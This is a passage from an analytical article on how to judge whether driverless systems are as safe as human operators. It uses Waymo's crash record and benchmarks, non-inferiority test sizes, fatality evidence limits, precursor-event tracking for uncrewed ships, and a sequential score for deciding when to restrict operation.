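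In the insurance institute's study of Waymo's cars, for example, Teoh and colleagues found a police-reportable crash rate with cyclists 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's cars had been in only three such crashes, too few to show whether they were more dangerous than human drivers or equally safe. Waymo's later figures count injury crashes over five times the distance. They list 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

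The margin decides how much evidence a non-inferiority test needs. For uncrewed ships whose true accident rate equals the crewed rate, an 80% chance of passing takes roughly this many voyages:

| Margin | Voyages needed | Years for ten ships making 500 voyages each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% worse | 660,000 | 132 |
| 25% worse | 115,000 | 23 |
| 50% worse | 33,000 | 6.6 |
| Twice as bad | 10,000 | 2 |

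A company will prefer a wide margin, so the authority should set it before anyone sees the results, based on how much extra harm people around the ships could be asked to accept. On a route with 5,000 voyages a year, a fleet could pass a test with a 50% margin despite having two or three extra accidents annually. That might be tolerable if the accidents only scrape paint at the quay, but not if they are collisions with ferries. If testing against a tolerable margin would take more voyages than the fleet will ever make, the authority should acknowledge that accident counts cannot show equivalence and ask for other evidence, rather than widen the margin until the fleet can complete the test.

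The authority should also compare each new software version with the original crewed baseline. If it instead allowed each version to be 10% worse than the last, the fifth could be 61% worse than a crewed ship.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that the larger the difference in performance, the fewer miles a developer needs to establish either superiority or non-inferiority. A developer who aims only for parity therefore has the hardest target to verify. Uncrewed ships with half the crewed accident rate would need about 16,000 voyages to pass with a 10% margin, instead of the 660,000 needed if the rates were equal.

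### The record of Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo has by far the largest record of driverless operation with published mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo announced the results on 24 September. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

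| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reductions vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

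The company's method has been peer reviewed, but its latest figures have not. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three journal papers it cites for the method, covering 56.7 million miles. It also found the largest reduction at junctions, where injury crash rates were 96% lower than the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%).

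Waymo employees wrote these papers. The best outside check is the study by Teoh and colleagues, which was funded by IIHS, a body financed by car insurers. In that study, police-reportable crashes were 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) and injury crashes were 81% lower (68% to 89%). It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in another seven Waymo crashes. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 72%. The insurance studies also favor Waymo, but the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted them with Waymo.

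None of these checks is fully independent, because the outside researchers rely on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate companies that report inconsistently, and Waymo publishes its data files so others can repeat the calculations.

The two groups' benchmarks differ more than their conclusions. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo added an estimate of unreported crashes and gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars mostly drive. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who saw only one benchmark would not know that the other differs about fivefold.

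Waymo's injury crash rate remains below the human rate under less favorable assumptions. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower when its own count of injury crashes, which includes minor alleged injuries, is compared with the institute's much lower human rate. It is hard to think of a reasonable adjustment that would make these cars worse than the average driver on the city streets they use.

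### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce an average of 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence about how Waymo's fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

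At the same human rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. However, its category of serious injury or worse includes deaths and contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any cases in which the company could not get the police report. If at most one of the three was fatal, the rate would be significantly below the human one. With two, the difference would fall just short of significance, and with three the test would be inconclusive. Publishing the number of fatal crashes would let outsiders do this calculation properly.

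Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This result is a reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that people cause now, but the simulation cannot reveal deaths that only software would cause, because the sample contains no such crashes.

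Serious injuries are far rarer than with human drivers. Deaths are probably rarer too, but the public record is not yet enough to establish this.

### What could make the comparison wrong

In 2025, researchers from Waymo, the insurance institute, Swiss Re and other organisations published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a set of recommendations for comparing automated cars with human drivers. Waymo reports that the checklist is being developed into an international standard. One of the simpler recommendations is to use crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because crashes per mile are easier to compare. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if it starts from 250,000, but cuts it by only 25% if it starts from 750,000. The more difficult recommendations are about matching the data on automated cars with the data on human drivers.

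**Road type and time of day.** Waymo's main comparison with human drivers excludes motorways and matches the parts of each city where its cars drive, but it does not account for time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added hourly traffic data to a comparison covering 127 million driverless miles. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were two to six times the average, and Waymo drove a disproportionate share of its miles at night. After adjustment, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than the human rate (77% to 88%), and its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 90% lower (78% to 100%), so time of day does not explain its advantage. Snow remains untested because these cities have almost none, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.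 The safety claim should therefore be limited to the conditions in the record.

Injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable measures than minor damage, but some official fields, such as whether a vehicle was towed, are less objective than they look. Companies tow automated cars that cannot restart their software, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 American crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. When Jang counted any towed vehicle as a sign of severity, automated cars seemed to have ten times the human share of reversing crashes, but no severe reversing crashes remained when only the other vehicle's tow counted. Analysts should repeat the comparison under several definitions of severity and also report the least favourable result.

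Waymo pools crashes from every software version, which can hide the effect of a bad update. If an update doubled the injury crash rate over the latest 20 million miles, it would cause about 13 extra crashes, but the overall reduction would slip only from 82% to 81%. Results for those 20 million miles alone would show 27 crashes instead of the expected 13. Companies should therefore publish results by software version or for a recent period, even though the uncertainty intervals will be wider.

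Waymo's safety record can be compared with that of human drivers even though remote staff assist its cars, because the claim is about the safety of people and machine together. But the record applies only to the staffing that produced it, so a company that halves the number of assistants per car has changed the system. Teoh and colleagues criticize federal crash reports for not distinguishing remote advice from remote driving. The remedy is for companies to publish how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, and how many cars each assistant serves.

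Waymo counts the worst injury to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its car, so injuries to pedestrians are included even when the car is empty. Its figures show 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. Airbags also deploy in an empty Waymo, so the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests that empty seats explain little of the result. But the comparison leaves out cases where a Waymo causes two other cars to collide without touching either, or delays an ambulance. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Cities could keep a separate log of blocked roads, delayed emergency vehicles and crashes without contact.

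Extra traffic can also shift harm. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride adds some risk however good the software is. Waymo's argument that crashes would increase only if its service raised total mileage by more than 80% is therefore too reassuring. With an injury crash rate 18% of the human one, the service reduces crashes only if every 100 robotaxi miles, including empty ones, replace at least 18 miles of human driving. A ride-hailing service probably meets that condition easily, but someone should measure how much human driving it replaces.

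Millions of miles are weak evidence about common-mode failures, which strike every car at once, because the miles are not independent trials. If the danger comes with new software, each release is one trial. Twenty major releases without a fleet-wide failure show only that the chance of one per release is below about 14%. Releasing software to a few vehicles first and disabling shared services in tests are better protection than waiting for more miles.

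One company's safety record is also weak evidence of another's safety. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's in the same city, based on about 750,000 Cruise miles.

### Why ships and airliners need other evidence

The coastal ship's developer cannot repeat what Waymo has done. If the ship has half the accident rate of crewed ships, it would need about 19,000 voyages for an 80% chance of showing that it is no worse. That would take one ship 39 years, and even ten ships would need four years, by which time the software and perhaps the operators would have changed. The accident rate of crewed ships is also uncertain, because a coastal route may have only a few thousand crewed voyages to compare with. Waymo compares its cars with billions of miles of human driving,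 so nearly all the uncertainty in its comparison comes from its own smaller record.

Equivalence is even harder to show for airliners because they are already so safe. To show from experience alone that a catastrophic failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, an airline would need three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft each flying 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years to accumulate those hours.

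Operators of both can monitor events that come before accidents and happen much more often. Airlines already search flight recordings for events such as unstable approaches. The coastal ship's operator could track these:

| Event | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Passing another vessel too closely | Whether the software and operator keep clear of traffic | The other vessel may have caused it |
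| Request for help | How often the software reaches its limits, and how busy operators are | Requests also fall if the software stops recognising problems |
| Failed handover | Whether operators really respond before the deadline | Easy requests can hide failures in hard ones |
| Safeguard that did not work when needed | Whether the safety case credited it correctly | Nobody notices if the other safeguards succeed |

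Close passes are especially useful because crewed ships broadcast their positions, so the operator can use the same software to count close passes by crewed ships on the same route. Suppose crewed ships pass too close to someone on 4 voyages in 100. An uncrewed ship with half that rate would have an 80% chance of passing a parity test after about 490 voyages, or one year.

Requests for help accumulate even faster. Showing a 95% success rate takes at least 59 requests, which a centre with six ships and 14 requests a day could collect in less than a week. The centre should analyse urgent requests separately, and collecting enough of those takes longer.

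Records of small events are evidence about accidents only if the two are linked. Close passes can support a claim about collisions, but a claim about fire needs its own tests, since a ship that keeps well clear of ferries can still catch fire. The operator should also log events automatically, so that the count does not depend on people reporting near misses.

### When to restrict operation

Tracking the incident rate alone is not enough when a fleet is growing. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends tracking harm per mile and total exposure separately. It estimates that incidents involving automated vehicles on American roads fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025, while mileage grew to 3.3 times its 2024 level, so the number of incidents almost doubled. Part of the fall in the rate may come from looser federal reporting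 rules since June 2025.

An operator needs to decide in advance which results will make it cut back, because a company with customers waiting will always find reasons to collect a little more data. For the coastal ship, the rule could be to restrict operation as soon as any of these happens:

1. **An event disproves an assumption in the safety case.** If one jammer blocks both radios, the ship has lost a safeguard, whether or not anyone was hurt.
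2. **One fault affects several ships.** Every ship that shares the faulty part or software comes under the restriction.
3. **The uncrewed ship contributes to a death or serious injury.** The restriction lasts at least until an independent investigation has found the cause.
4. **Smaller events exceed the permitted rate.** The operator keeps a running score for each type of event.

The score for the last trigger is

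*S* = 0.69 × *x* − *μ*

where *x* is the number of bad events since the last major change, and *μ* is the number expected at the highest rate the safety case allows. The operator restricts operation when *S* reaches 3. At that point, the record is 20 times as likely under a doubled rate as under the permitted one. If the true rate is within the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 3, however often the operator checks. An ordinary significance test repeated every month could raise a false alarm in almost half of all years.

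Suppose the safety case allows 5% of handovers to fail. With 14 requests a day, the operator expects at most 7 failures in ten days. Fifteen failures would give a score of 3.4 and trigger the restriction. If the failure rate doubled to 10%, the score would reach the limit after about 11 days on average. The same score would take years to reach its limit for collisions, so a single serious collision has its own trigger.

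The company can restrict operation without stopping it by returning to the last conditions in which the evidence was adequate, perhaps with one ship per operator, sailing only in daylight, or with a crew back on board. It should widen the operational envelope again only after it has fixed the cause and the new record passes the non-inferiority test for the smaller events. A shared hazard may call for a quicker and broader response, even if the average record is excellent, as Waymo's is. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not cope with floods.
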